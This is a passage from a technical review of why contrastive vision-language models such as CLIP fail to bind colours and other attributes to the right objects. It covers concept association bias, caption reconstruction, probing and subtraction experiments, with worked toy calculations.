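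The contrastive models' errors are better evidence. With two objects, 47% of these errors were swapped captions, although at most two of the 15 alternatives were swaps, so binding remains the largest single problem. But in the other errors, the models chose captions that repeated a colour or an object, which a good bag-of-words model should avoid. If colours and shapes have perpendicular vectors of equal length, adding the concept vectors gives "a red cube and a red sphere" a cosine of 0.82 with a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, compared with 1 for the correct caption (calculated here).

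Sbrolli and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 Giant on the same two-object combinations with and without a realistic background. With the background, the model scored 3 points lower on colour swaps and 14 points higher on position swaps. They suggest that the background adds distracting colours but also provides cues about the layout.

### Separating binding from the length of the caption

Captions that describe several objects are also longer, and the length itself could cause errors. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish errors in combining parts from errors in recognising them. They tested seven models, including OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, on captions built from annotated photographs.

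In the first test, a caption with $N$ parts is compared with $N$ wrong versions, each with one part replaced, and the model has to score the correct caption above all of them. The second test splits the caption into $N$ short ones, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and makes the same replacements. The model has to get all $N$ short comparisons right. The difference between the two scores shows how much accuracy the model loses when it has to combine the parts. On captions with objects and attributes, OpenCLIP lost 2 percentage points, while SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding each lost about 12. CE-CLIP, which had trained on hard negatives, scored 20 points higher on the full captions than on the short ones.

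A second experiment varied how many objects, attributes and relations a caption mentioned. Each additional attribute lowered accuracy on replaced attributes by 2.4 to 4.1 points, depending on the model and the type of caption. Additional objects hardly ever lowered it and often raised it slightly. The fixed length of the embedding vector alone would not explain this difference. If a caption embedding is a normalised sum of $N$ perpendicular parts, replacing one lowers its cosine with a perfectly matching image from 1 to $(N-1)/N$, so every additional part, of whatever kind, would make the replacement harder to detect (worked here).

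However, each of these wrong captions introduces something absent from the annotated scene rather than swapping words within the caption. A model could therefore reject "a white sofa" just because nothing in the picture is white. The study shows that models make errors on long captions even when the task doesn't require binding, but it doesn't measure how well they bind.

Gandhi and colleagues leave open whether the encoders fail to record the parts or the comparison between image and text fails to use them. Caption-choice tests cannot settle this, because their results depend only on which caption scores higher.

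Diwan and colleagues rewrote Winoground's captions so that a linear classifier could easily separate the embeddings of the two captions in an item, but the models still didn't do better. They suspect that the main problem is combining image and text rather than understanding the sentence. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, the matrix model reached 99% on the two-object training scenes with CLIP's image embeddings unchanged. Some of that may be memorisation, since scores for held-out combinations were low, but it suggests that the image embeddings contain more about which colour belongs to which shape than CLIP can retrieve with its own caption embeddings.

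## Concept association bias, an error from learned object-attribute links

CLIP's choice between two captions with the same words is often close to random. When the captions differ in a colour word, CLIP can be wrong almost every time. When it is shown a lemon next to an aubergine (eggplant) and asked for the colour of the lemon, it tends to answer purple. *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) named this error concept association bias.

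### A lemon beside an aubergine

They took pictures of 13 kinds of fruit and vegetable from the Natural-Color Dataset, all on white backgrounds, and placed two different kinds side by side to make 494 images. CLIP scored each image against five sentences such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple", with one sentence each for red, yellow, purple, green and orange. For pictures of a single item, the sentences used "the object" instead of the item's name. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

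CLIP identified an item's colour correctly 92.9% of the time when the item was alone in the picture. When there were two items, it was right 1.1% of the time and gave the other item's colour 93.2% of the time. In a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, it labelled the aubergine yellow. It also scored "purple lemon" above "yellow lemon" when those were the only two options.

The bias score compares the two kinds of answer. If $A_{\text{right}}$ is the share of answers with the named object's colour and $A_{\text{other}}$ the share with the other object's colour, then

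$$\text{bias}=\frac{A_{\text{other}}-A_{\text{right}}+1}{2}$$

A model that is always right scores 0, and one that always gives the other object's colour scores 1. CLIP scored 0.961. A score of 0.5 could come from a model that splits its answers evenly between the two colours or from one that always names a colour absent from the picture, so interpreting the score also requires the two accuracies.

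The error hardly depended on the items' arrangement or relative size. The score stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 across nine CLIP image encoders. The error also persisted when the sentence was changed, even to nonsense such as "The color of purple is lemon" or to the negated "The color of the lemon is not purple".

Yamada and colleagues used colour questions from VQA-v2, a dataset of questions about pictures, to test whether the error matters for ordinary photographs. They inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes by hand and attributed about half to this bias. In one picture of a banana with black-and-white portraits, CLIP called the banana black.

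### How "lemon" accounts for the yellow

Yamada and colleagues explain the error by how much of the picture each caption covers. In a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, the word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon's colour, because lemons are usually yellow, so adding "yellow" contributes little. Adding "purple" accounts for part of the aubergine, which the caption would otherwise leave out. "Purple lemon" therefore covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon", even though it is false.

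This explanation requires CLIP's vector for "lemon" to contain some yellow. Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Is BERT Blind?*, found good evidence of such links between objects and colours using only the text encoder. They embedded a phrase like "a picture of a [blank] banana", filled the blank with each of nine colours, and picked the colour that changed the embedding least. With the best prompt, this gave the usual colour for 80% of 15 fruits and vegetables and for 84% of a second list of 52 words. BERT, which learned only from text, reached 40% and 35% when it predicted the missing word.

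A small model shows how such links can produce the wrong answer (worked here, not taken from a source). Let $l$, $y$, $e$ and $p$ be vectors of length one, all at right angles, for the lemon, yellow, the eggplant and purple. The image is a plain sum of what it shows:

$$x=l+y+e+p$$

Each word mostly stands for its own concept but also contains half of the associated one:

$$\text{lemon}=l+0.5y,\qquad \text{yellow}=y+0.5l,\qquad \text{purple}=p+0.5e$$

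Adding the words gives the captions:

$$\text{yellow lemon}=1.5l+1.5y,\qquad \text{purple lemon}=l+0.5y+p+0.5e$$

Both have a dot product of 3 with the image. But "yellow lemon" puts all its weight on two directions, which makes it longer, with a length of 2.12 against 1.58. The image has length 2, so the cosines are

$$\frac{3}{2\times2.12}\approx0.71\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3}{2\times1.58}\approx0.95$$

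and "purple lemon" wins. An absent colour does badly, as CLIP's answers would suggest. If "green" is linked to broccoli in the same way, "green lemon" scores only 0.47.

The strength of the link matters. If each word contains a share $a$ of the associated concept instead of half, "yellow lemon" still scores 0.71, while "purple lemon" scores

$$\frac{1+a}{\sqrt{2(1+a^2)}}$$

Without any link ($a=0$), the two captions tie. A link of 0.1 raises the score for "purple lemon" to 0.77, and at CLIP's final temperature of about 0.01, this favours it by roughly 800 to one. A weak association could therefore cause a nearly universal error.

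Yamada and colleagues used ConceptNet, a database of related words, to test the effect of association strength. For each of eight objects, such as a car or a cat, they took five related words in order of strength and asked CLIP which word went with the object. The bias shrank as the association weakened, although the results were noisy.

They also checked whether a colour can fully replace an object's name. When the possible answers included both colours and names such as "eggplant", CLIP mostly chose the names. The small model would score "purple" and "eggplant" equally here, but it would also score the name higher if objects had more weight in the image than colours.

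### Objects in unusual colours

Unusual colours should remove the bias. If the lemon is red and the aubergine is green, the word "lemon" no longer accounts for the lemon's colour, so "red" and "green" each add one thing that is in the picture. In the small model, "red lemon" and "green lemon" both score 0.63.

Yamada and colleagues made such pictures with Stable Diffusion and removed the bad ones by hand. CLIP named the colour of a single item correctly about 80% of the time. With two items, it gave the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other item's colour 51.7%. Recolouring the original pictures gave a similar result. The error therefore depends on the usual colours being present, not just on the aubergine being beside the lemon.

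CLIP can also give the wrong object's colour for reasons other than a learned association. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (*Color in Visual-Language Models*, 2025) tested CLIP on simple shapes against plain backgrounds, asking for the colour of "the object" or "the background", words with no usual colour. When both parts were coloured, CLIP was right 83% of the time for the object and 81% for the background, so its score reflects some pairing of colours with parts in these simple pictures. But when the object was black, white or grey on a coloured background, CLIP gave the background's colour over 99% of the time. This looks like a general preference for colours over greys, and a high bias score alone couldn't distinguish that preference from a learned association.

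### A replication with more attributes

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger open-source model of the same design. They used captions such as "a red strawberry and another object", and also tested parts, materials, shapes, sizes and temperatures. A wrong caption might describe a tree with wheels or hot ice cream.

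They compared OpenCLIP with a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same text encoder. Stable Diffusion learns to remove noise from pictures using their captions. The classifier adds noise to a picture and picks the caption that lets the model predict that noise best.

| Attribute | OpenCLIP, right | OpenCLIP, other object's | Diffusion, right | Diffusion, other object's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
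| Usual colours | 11.2% | 86.7% | 21.2% | 64.0% |
| Unusual colours | 61.9% | 36.1% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Parts | 9.5% | 60.2% | 11.2% | 16.0% |
| Materials | 25.9% | 44.5% | 7.9% | 15.6% |
| Shapes | 38.2% | 61.9% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Sizes | 33.8% | 66.2% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Temperatures | 25.8% | 74.2% | 48.7% | 51.3% |

OpenCLIP gave the other object's attribute more often than the right one in every row except unusual colours. The part-whole result agrees with an earlier test by Yamada and colleagues, who used 356 rendered scenes and eight pairs such as plant and leaves or camera and lens. The part-whole result is weaker evidence than the colour result, because OpenCLIP recognised the right part only 36% of the time even when the object was alone.

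The diffusion classifier had a lower bias score in every row. Fathi and colleagues also report that it was right more often in every category, but their own figures for materials contradict this. Both systems use the same text encoder, so the comparison suggests that the encoder isn't solely responsible for the size of the bias.

Maps of the diffusion model's errors fit the coverage explanation. In a picture of a carrot next to an aubergine, both in their usual colours, the mismatch with the caption was concentrated on the aubergine, whichever colour the caption gave the carrot. When the colours were swapped, the mismatch moved to the carrot. Because these maps come from a diffusion model, they are only indirect evidence about CLIP.

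### Contrastive loss and other training objectives

Yamada and colleagues ran the fruit test on several models that score or generate text in different ways. BLIP and BLIP-2 each combine three methods. The contrastive method compares separate image and text embeddings, as CLIP does. The matching method processes the image and text together and predicts whether they match. The captioning method generates text word by word. OFA also generates text this way, but it has no contrastive training.

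| Model | Right colour | Other object's colour | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% | 0.961 |
| BLIP, contrastive | 8.6% | 87.9% | 0.896 |
| BLIP, matching | 12.3% | 84.1% | 0.859 |
| BLIP-2, contrastive | 13.8% | 84.0% | 0.851 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 33.0% | 62.7% | 0.648 |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 35.9% | 55.8% | 0.599 |
| BLIP, captioning | 43.8% | 47.1% | 0.516 |
| BLIP-2 with the language model FlanT5 | 60.4% | 37.7% | 0.386 |
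| OFA | 85.5% | 7.8% | 0.111 |

The contrastive method had the highest score within both BLIP and BLIP-2. This is better evidence about the effect of the loss than the gap between CLIP and OFA, which also differ in training data and design. However, it doesn't isolate that effect, because the matching and captioning methods also let words and image regions interact.

Another weakness of the test is that all the fruit has its usual colour, so a model could answer "yellow" for every lemon without using the picture. OFA's 85.5% may reflect binding, knowledge of usual fruit colours, or both.

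### What fine-tuning changed

That weakness matters for the attempt to reduce the bias. Yamada and colleagues added a transformer on top of CLIP's two encoders, so that information from image and text could interact, and trained it on VQA-v2. In one version they left CLIP itself unchanged, and in the other they trained it too:

| | Usual colours, right | Usual colours, other object's | Unusual colours, right | Unusual colours, other object's |
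|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% | 43.6% | 51.7% |
| Added transformer, CLIP unchanged | 35.2% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| Added transformer, CLIP also trained | 32.8% | 16.8% | 21.6% | 13.2% |

The bias score fell to 0.371 and 0.420, and across five models of this kind, those with lower bias did better on VQA-v2. But on unusual colours, the new models were right only half as often as the original CLIP, and most of their answers named neither colour in the picture. Yamada and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the models which colours objects usually have. A model that had learned to match each colour to its object should also have improved on the red lemon.

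One variant did improve, combining CLIP's image encoder with word vectors from BERT and first training on 9.18 million image-text pairs. On unusual colours, it was right 57.4% of the time and gave the other object's colour 10.5% of the time. This suggests that deeper interaction between image and text can help with binding, but may require much more training than VQA-v2 provides.

### Systematic error and indifference

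Concept association bias and indifference between swapped captions can both result from concept-level sums. What differs is how much of the picture each caption covers:

| Picture | What the caption names | Correct caption | Wrong caption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual colours | Only the lemon | 0.71 | 0.95 | Nearly always wrong |
| Unusual colours | Only the lemon | 0.63 | 0.63 | Either colour equally often |
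| Usual colours | Both objects | 1 | 1 | Either caption equally often |

In the last row, "a yellow lemon and a purple aubergine" and the swapped version contain the same words, so they cover the same things and tie. Kang and colleagues ran a two-choice test on pairs of fruit from the same dataset. Two CLIP models scored 63% and 71%, and SigLIP scored 54%. The captions used to train their own scoring method named both items. If the test captions did too, the coverage explanation predicts no bias towards the wrong answer. The two CLIP models may have scored above 50% because purple lemons are implausible, or because their embeddings contain some information about the pairing.

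The bias score is a poor substitute for a word-swap test such as Winoground. BLIP's matching method and BLIP-2's contrastive method have almost the same bias scores, 0.859 and 0.851, but their Winoground group scores are 20.6% and 8.5%.

A model could record which colour belongs to which object and still label the lemon purple (worked here). Suppose the image in the small model also contains one interaction term for the yellow lemon and one for the purple aubergine, each of length 0.5 and at right angles to everything else. Each caption contains the term for each pair it names. When the captions name both objects, the correct one scores 0.99 and the swapped one 0.92, so the model passes the word-swap test. When they name only the lemon, "purple lemon" scores 0.85 and "yellow lemon" 0.70. The interaction terms would need a length of about 0.9, nearly as much as the concepts themselves, for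 "yellow lemon" to score higher.

OpenCLIP's results fit this pattern. It was right 62% of the time with unusual colours, when coverage favours neither answer, which suggests that its score contains some information about the pairing. It was right only 11% of the time with usual colours.

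## What each encoder knows on its own

A wrong answer in a word-swap test doesn't show whether an encoder lost the pairing of attributes and objects or the similarity score failed to reflect it. Two groups looked for the pairing by studying the encoders separately and reached opposite conclusions. One blames the text encoder, while the other finds the pairing in both encoders and blames the way their outputs are compared. Both groups tested the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14.

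### Reconstructing captions from their embeddings

If an embedding preserves everything in a caption, a good enough decoder should be able to recover the caption from it. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained the language model T5-large to do this. They left CLIP's weights unchanged and passed each embedding through a linear layer and a normalisation step before giving it to the decoder. They trained only on the captions in Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web images.

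For the test they wrote CompPrompts, a set of 18,100 short descriptions with one or two nouns and up to two attributes. The attributes are adjectives, verbs, positions and times. The nouns name people and animals, and random pairing produces descriptions such as "a crab lifting a rhino", which the decoder can't guess from what is common. A reconstruction counts as correct only if every word matches. These are the percentages for some of the types, each shown by an example:

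| Text encoder | All types | "an orange cat" | "a cat and a dog" | "an orange cat and a brown dog" | "a cat chasing a dog" | "a cat to the left of a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.2 | 38.2 | 13.4 | 17.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.5 | 81.8 | 48.4 | 23.6 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| NegCLIP | 28.6 | 42.2 | 52.8 | 35.6 | 39.4 | 36.2 |
| SBERT | 41.6 | 91.8 | 56.0 | 32.8 | 48.8 | 44.8 |

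Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on hard negatives. It has the same 512 dimensions as the original but more than twice the overall score, so vector size can't explain the original's low score. SBERT, which was trained only on text, also scores higher than ViT-L/14 with the same 768 dimensions, although its training data included COCO captions. The overall scores exclude numbers and negation, on which the CLIP-type encoders did even worse, averaging 5.1% on prompts such as "two cats" and 13.0% on prompts such as "a cat that is not yawning".

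To check the method, Kamath and colleagues trained another T5 encoder specifically to produce vectors from which T5 could rebuild the caption. With 1,024 dimensions, it reached 92.9%. A single vector can therefore hold these captions, and the decoder can write them.

On prompts that require binding an attribute to the correct noun, reconstructions that contained all the right words had them in the wrong order 52% of the time for ViT-B/32, 56% for ViT-L/14, 44% for SBERT and 37% for NegCLIP. A decoder guessing between two arrangements of an unordered bag of words would be wrong half the time.

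These results don't clearly show that the embeddings lost information. With ViT-B/32, the decoder recovered only 3% of prompts as simple as "a cat", but 38% of prompts like "an orange cat", which also require the noun. This is probably because the decoder learned from web captions, which are usually longer, and so it adds details. For example, it turned "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", so the embedding evidently contained the tarantula.

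Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that T5 may write "a dog chasing a cat" instead of "a cat chasing a dog" because the first sentence is more common. They reply that the comparison is fair because every encoder is tested with the same decoder. This supports the ranking of encoders, but not the claim that information missing from the reconstruction is missing from the embedding.

Other decoders can recover much more from a single vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a method that guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess, over several rounds. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), the method's best result was exact recovery of 92% of texts of 32 word pieces. This shows that one failed pass through a decoder is weak evidence that an embedding lacks the information.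 But the embeddings came from dedicated text models, so CLIP's may not hold as much.

### Does reconstruction predict matching?

To connect the text encoder with the behaviour of the whole model, Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of COCO photographs and wrote a caption for each picture. The two captions in a pair differ by one word. They scored the model as in Winoground, where random scores would succeed 25% of the time on each measure. The table shows the results for ViT-L/14, next to its reconstruction scores on comparable prompts:

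| What differs | Reconstructed | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 81.8% | 65% | 85% |
| Verb, one noun | 71.6% | 84% | 89% |
| Verb, two nouns | 37.2% | 46% | 63% |
| Before or after | 26.8% | 7% | 30% |
| Left or right, one noun | 28.5% | 4% | 15% |
| Left or right, two nouns | 4.4% | 4% | 8% |

They then ran the decoder on the photographs' captions and judged the results by hand. When the decoder failed on at least one caption in a pair, CLIP failed the image score 96% of the time and the text score 83% of the time. When the decoder got both captions right, CLIP still failed the image score 59% of the time and the text score 47% of the time. They conclude that recoverable text is necessary for good matching but not sufficient, so they call the text encoder a bottleneck.

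Random scores would fail 75% of the time, so the contrast between 96% and 59% is substantial. But part of it may come from the mix of items, since captions about left and right are hard for both the decoder and CLIP. In the other models, too, the decoder's accuracy is only loosely connected to the model's scores. The decoder recovered 92% of left-right prompts with one noun from RoBERTa-CLIP, whose text encoder started from a language model, but the model's image score on such items was 1%. On adjectives, the decoder recovered only 17% of the model's prompts, yet the model had an image score of 80% and a text score of 87%. Its text encoder must encode many adjectives that the decoder fails to reproduce.

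The photograph pairs don't test binding, because none of them swaps attributes between two objects. The adjective items contrast captions such as "a blue fire hydrant" and "a white fire hydrant", which a bag of words can tell apart. The evidence that CLIP's text encoder loses the pairing of adjectives and nouns therefore comes only from the reconstructions.

### Reading each object's colour

Koishigarina and colleagues asked a much narrower question, which is whether a linear probe can name the colour of a given object, such as the cube. The table shows the accuracy of their probes, averaged over objects, next to CLIP's own accuracy on word-swap tests with the same kind of scene:

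| Scenes | Image probe | Text probe | Word-swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

These are accuracies on test scenes for ViT-L/14. The smaller ViT-B/32 reached between 0.90 and 0.97 from images and at least 0.98 from text.

The researchers tested the probe on held-out pairs of coloured objects, such as a brown cube with a red cylinder, but brown cubes still appeared in training next to other objects. A probe can therefore learn a direction for "brown cube" and apply it to the test scenes, without having to infer what a brown cube would look like from other brown things and other cubes. This is a reasonable test of whether the embedding records which colour belongs to which shape, but it doesn't test whether the embedding does so by a general rule.

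Koishigarina and colleagues also compared the weights of the image and text probes, which should be similar if both encoders record the pairing along the same directions. The cosine similarity between them was 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. Many different sets of weights can solve the same classification problem, so a low cosine only suggests that the directions differ. But it fits the case worked out earlier, in which both encoders record the pairing and matching still fails because they use different directions. They also found that applying a linear map to the text embeddings largely restores matching.

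### What the probes should be compared with

The researchers compare their probe scores with a floor of 0.12 for CLEVR and PUG:SPARE, the result of guessing among eight colours. This is too low. Even with a perfect bag of words, the probe would only have to guess between the two colours in the scene. In PUG:SPARE, where they always differ, that gives an accuracy of one half. In CLEVR the two objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, and then there is nothing to guess, so the floor is (calculated here)

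$$\frac18\cdot1+\frac78\cdot\frac12=\frac{9}{16}\approx0.56$$

The same arithmetic may affect the word-swap score. If both objects are red, swapping their colours leaves the caption unchanged. If these ties count as correct, a model that guesses on all other scenes would score 0.56 on CLEVR, the same as CLIP.

Koishigarina and colleagues built a more demanding control by giving CLIP's encoders random weights and training them only to identify which colours were present, without assigning the colours to objects. Probes on the resulting CLEVR embeddings reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. They interpret the gap between these scores and CLIP's as confirmation that bag-of-words models lack the structure needed for binding.

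But 0.85 is far above 0.56, so the control's text embeddings contain considerable information about the pairing. Training rewarded a list of colours and didn't penalise other information in the embedding. A transformer that reads words in order can retain some of that order in its embedding without being trained to. The control is unfair to the encoders in another way, because its labels named only colours. If an encoder hasn't learned to distinguish cubes from spheres, its embedding can't indicate the cube's colour, however well it keeps objects apart. A better control would learn to list both colours and shapes.

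A familiar difficulty with probes is that a high score may partly reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends also running each probe on arbitrary labels that it can only memorise. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% when every word had a random label, so much of its high score on the real task was due to that capacity.

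CLIP's image encoder still has a clear advantage when compared with the trained control instead of 0.12, scoring 0.96 against the control's 0.66. The advantage is smaller for text, where the control leaves less room for improvement.

### More objects and a hidden target

The task gets harder with more objects, because a scene may contain several cubes and the probe must get all their colours right. Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLEVR scenes with two to ten objects. The probe's accuracy stayed above 0.8 on text but fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 on images. They suggest that text does better because separate words keep the objects apart, whereas an image encoder must first disentangle the pixels.

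These results suggest that if one encoder loses more of the pairing, it is the image encoder. Kamath and colleagues found that text embeddings lose information, but they didn't examine image encoders, so their finding doesn't show that image embeddings lose less.

A second experiment is adapted from research on human vision. Each image shows many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contain one red sphere. The red sphere shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the spheres, so only the combination is unique. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to detect it, using 800 images for each number of objects and 100 for testing. Accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, and a version with coloured letters gave similar results. Accuracy was no better than chance when CLIP had to choose between two captions, one with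 and one without the red sphere, or when the classifier used embeddings from an untrained encoder.

The list of colours and shapes is the same with and without the target, so an embedding that recorded only this list would be useless here. One that also recorded amounts would not be (worked here). Without the target, there are as many red things as cubes. With it, there is one more red thing than there are cubes:

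| | Red things | Cubes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ red cubes and some green spheres | $n$ | $n$ | 0 |
| The same scene plus a red sphere | $n+1$ | $n$ | 1 |

A linear classifier can compute this difference from a concept-level sum in which repeated concepts add up. It would then detect the red sphere without any record of which shape is red. CLIP is poor at counting, and a difference of one among 35 objects would be faint, so the classifier may not work this way. But the experiment doesn't rule it out. To do so, both kinds of image would need the same total numbers of red things, green things, cubes and spheres.

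In any case, the untrained encoder's failure means that CLIP's training produced whatever the classifier used. This isn't obvious for the probes on two-object scenes.

### Subtracting objects and concepts

Uselis and colleagues also subtracted from each scene embedding either the vectors they had estimated for its two objects or those for its colours and animals (adjectives and nouns for text). They then trained new probes on what remained.

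As before, an answer counts for objects only if both objects present rank above every absent one. These are the accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/32 and for the same architecture with random weights:

| Encoder | Subtracted | Text, concepts | Text, objects | Image, concepts | Image, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CLIP | Concept vectors | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
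| CLIP | Object vectors | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Untrained | Nothing | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Untrained | Concept vectors | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Untrained | Object vectors | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

When the concept vectors are subtracted, the probes can no longer identify colours but still identify most whole objects. When the object vectors are subtracted, they can identify neither. Uselis and colleagues conclude that the object vectors are responsible for binding within each encoder. Their appendix gives lower figures for CLIP's image embeddings. On PUG:SPARE, object accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.73 when the concept vectors are subtracted. On CLEVR and CLEVR-2D, it is 0.77 to 0.79 after the subtraction.

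We learn little from the collapse after subtracting object vectors, because it follows almost entirely from how the researchers computed those vectors (worked here). The vector for "red lion" is the average embedding of all scenes with a red lion. Subtracting it from those scenes leaves them with nearly the same average as all other scenes. A linear probe trained in the usual way can detect an object only if scenes with the object differ on average from scenes without it. Without that difference, the probe can do no better than ignore the embedding. The same would happen with almost any encoder, and it did with the untrained ones, whose scores fell to 0.01 and 0.00.

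As a check, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the wrong object vectors, and object accuracy stayed high. But they chose the wrong vectors by a fixed rule, so they might subtract the "green bear" vector from every red lion. The subtracted vector then indicates which object was there. This would explain why removing the wrong vectors raised the untrained encoders' accuracy, from 0.60 to 0.93 for text and from 0.71 to 0.88 for images. Choosing the wrong vectors at random for each scene would avoid this problem.

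Subtracting concept vectors is the more revealing half of the experiment. A scene and its swapped version contain the same concepts, so they lose the same vector and the distance between them necessarily stays the same. The remainder consists mainly of interaction terms, and a linear probe might not have been able to name the objects from it. In CLIP's text encoder, the probe still names them almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, compared with 0.26 in the untrained encoder. Training evidently gave the text encoder much stronger or more orderly interaction terms.

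The case for learned binding is weaker for images. After the same subtraction, the untrained encoder scores 0.66 and CLIP scores 0.85, or 0.73 according to the appendix. Before subtraction, the untrained image encoder scores 0.71. A pure bag of concepts can't score above 0.5 because it can't separate a scene from its swapped version, so an image encoder with random weights is not a pure bag of concepts. It mixes the patches of the picture, and a patch that contains part of a red lion contributes something that neither a red zebra nor a blue lion would.

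DINOv2, which was trained without captions, reached 0.79 on PUG:SPARE before the subtraction and 0.62 after it. Pairing can therefore be read from image embeddings even if the encoder was trained without captions or a contrastive loss between images and text, and some of it can be read even if the encoder was never trained.

### Why the two studies disagree

Results conflict most sharply for the text encoder of ViT-L/14. Koishigarina and colleagues read the cube's colour from its embeddings without error. When Kamath and colleagues' decoder produced all the right words, it arranged them wrongly more than half the time. Both results can be correct because the two readouts had different training and different tasks.

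The probe only has to choose one of eight colours for a shape already known to be present. It trains on hundreds of captions with the same template as the test captions, and each coloured shape appears many times. The decoder has to write the whole description, using nouns from a large vocabulary and sentence forms that weren't in its training data. It was trained on web captions, where the meanings of the words often make clear which adjective goes with which noun, so it may never have learned to read the pairing from the embedding.

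The range of content also differs. CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes, few enough for each to have its own unrelated direction in the embedding. Hundreds of animals, adjectives and verbs form far too many combinations for that. A text encoder could therefore represent "red cube and blue sphere" clearly but "a koala yawning and a brown rhino" badly.

Neither group ran the experiment that would distinguish these explanations. One could train linear probes on the varied sentences of CompPrompts, or train the T5 decoder on captions together with their swapped versions. If the decoder arranged the words correctly after this training, its earlier errors would have come from how it was trained before. If it still failed, the text encoder would be losing the pairing once the content goes beyond a few colours and shapes. Kamath and colleagues note that a second method, such as a linear probe, could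 reveal more than their decoder alone.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, quotes earlier studies that took a failed probe to mean that the information is absent. One of them adds that the information may be missing only in a form suited to the representation's likely use. CLIP's embeddings are mainly used by taking the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding. By that standard, the pairing of attributes with objects is missing even if a probe can find it.

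A probe's success doesn't show that a model needs the information the probe recovers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes recovered linguistic properties that the models didn't need for this task, including properties distributed as random noise. So the pairing could be readable from CLIP's embeddings only because it was in the input and nothing removed it. The high scores of untrained encoders make this a serious possibility, at least for images.

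The text encoder does limit the score in one respect, since the distance between two caption embeddings caps the difference in their scores. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* compared this distance with accuracy on SugarCrepe in 14 models and found a correlation of 0.99 across the benchmark's subsets. Swapped captions had both the smallest distances and the lowest accuracy. However, the correlation is based on only a handful of subsets, and captions that name an absent object are easier for other reasons too. Even the small distance between swapped captions in ViT-B/32 would allow a score difference several times larger than CLIP needs at its final temperature.

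Researchers still build on both diagnoses. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) focuses on the text encoder, citing its weaknesses, and *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) trains that encoder so a decoder can reconstruct captions from its output. *BindCLIP* (2026) instead starts from the view that the pairing survives in each encoder and gets lost between them.

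### Before everything becomes one vector

A third diagnosis attributes the loss to reducing each input to a single vector. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) made pairs of CLEVR scenes that differ only by a swap. A model scored on a pair only if it chose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. CLIP ViT-B/32 averaged 1.4%. The researchers then cut each image into overlapping crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat", embedded all the pieces with the unchanged encoders, and matched each phrase to its best crop. The average score rose to 24.9%, and the score on colour swaps rose from 1.5% to 76.5%.

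This shows that CLIP can recognise a single coloured object seen more or less alone, as Lewis and colleagues also found. It doesn't show that the embedding of the whole scene contains the pairing of colours with objects, because each crop or phrase already isolates one object with its colour before CLIP embeds it.

A second, more direct comparison comes from Miranda and colleagues, who trained a small transformer on COCO to compare images and captions, leaving CLIP's encoders unchanged. The transformer scored 1.2% on the swapped scenes when it received only the two finished embeddings, and 15.1% when it received the separate vectors for image patches and word pieces. With a newer model, Perception Encoder, the scores were 1.9% and 30.0%. The pairing thus seems easier to extract from the patch and word vectors than from the finished embeddings.

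CLIP's 15.1% is still slightly below the 16.7% expected from random scores, so only Perception Encoder's result clearly shows successful binding. The low score from finished embeddings also doesn't contradict the colour probe results. The probes were trained on scenes where the correct answer was the pairing of colour and object, while the transformer was trained on ordinary COCO captions, which did little to reward learning the pairing.

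## Does the contrastive loss reward encoding who has what?

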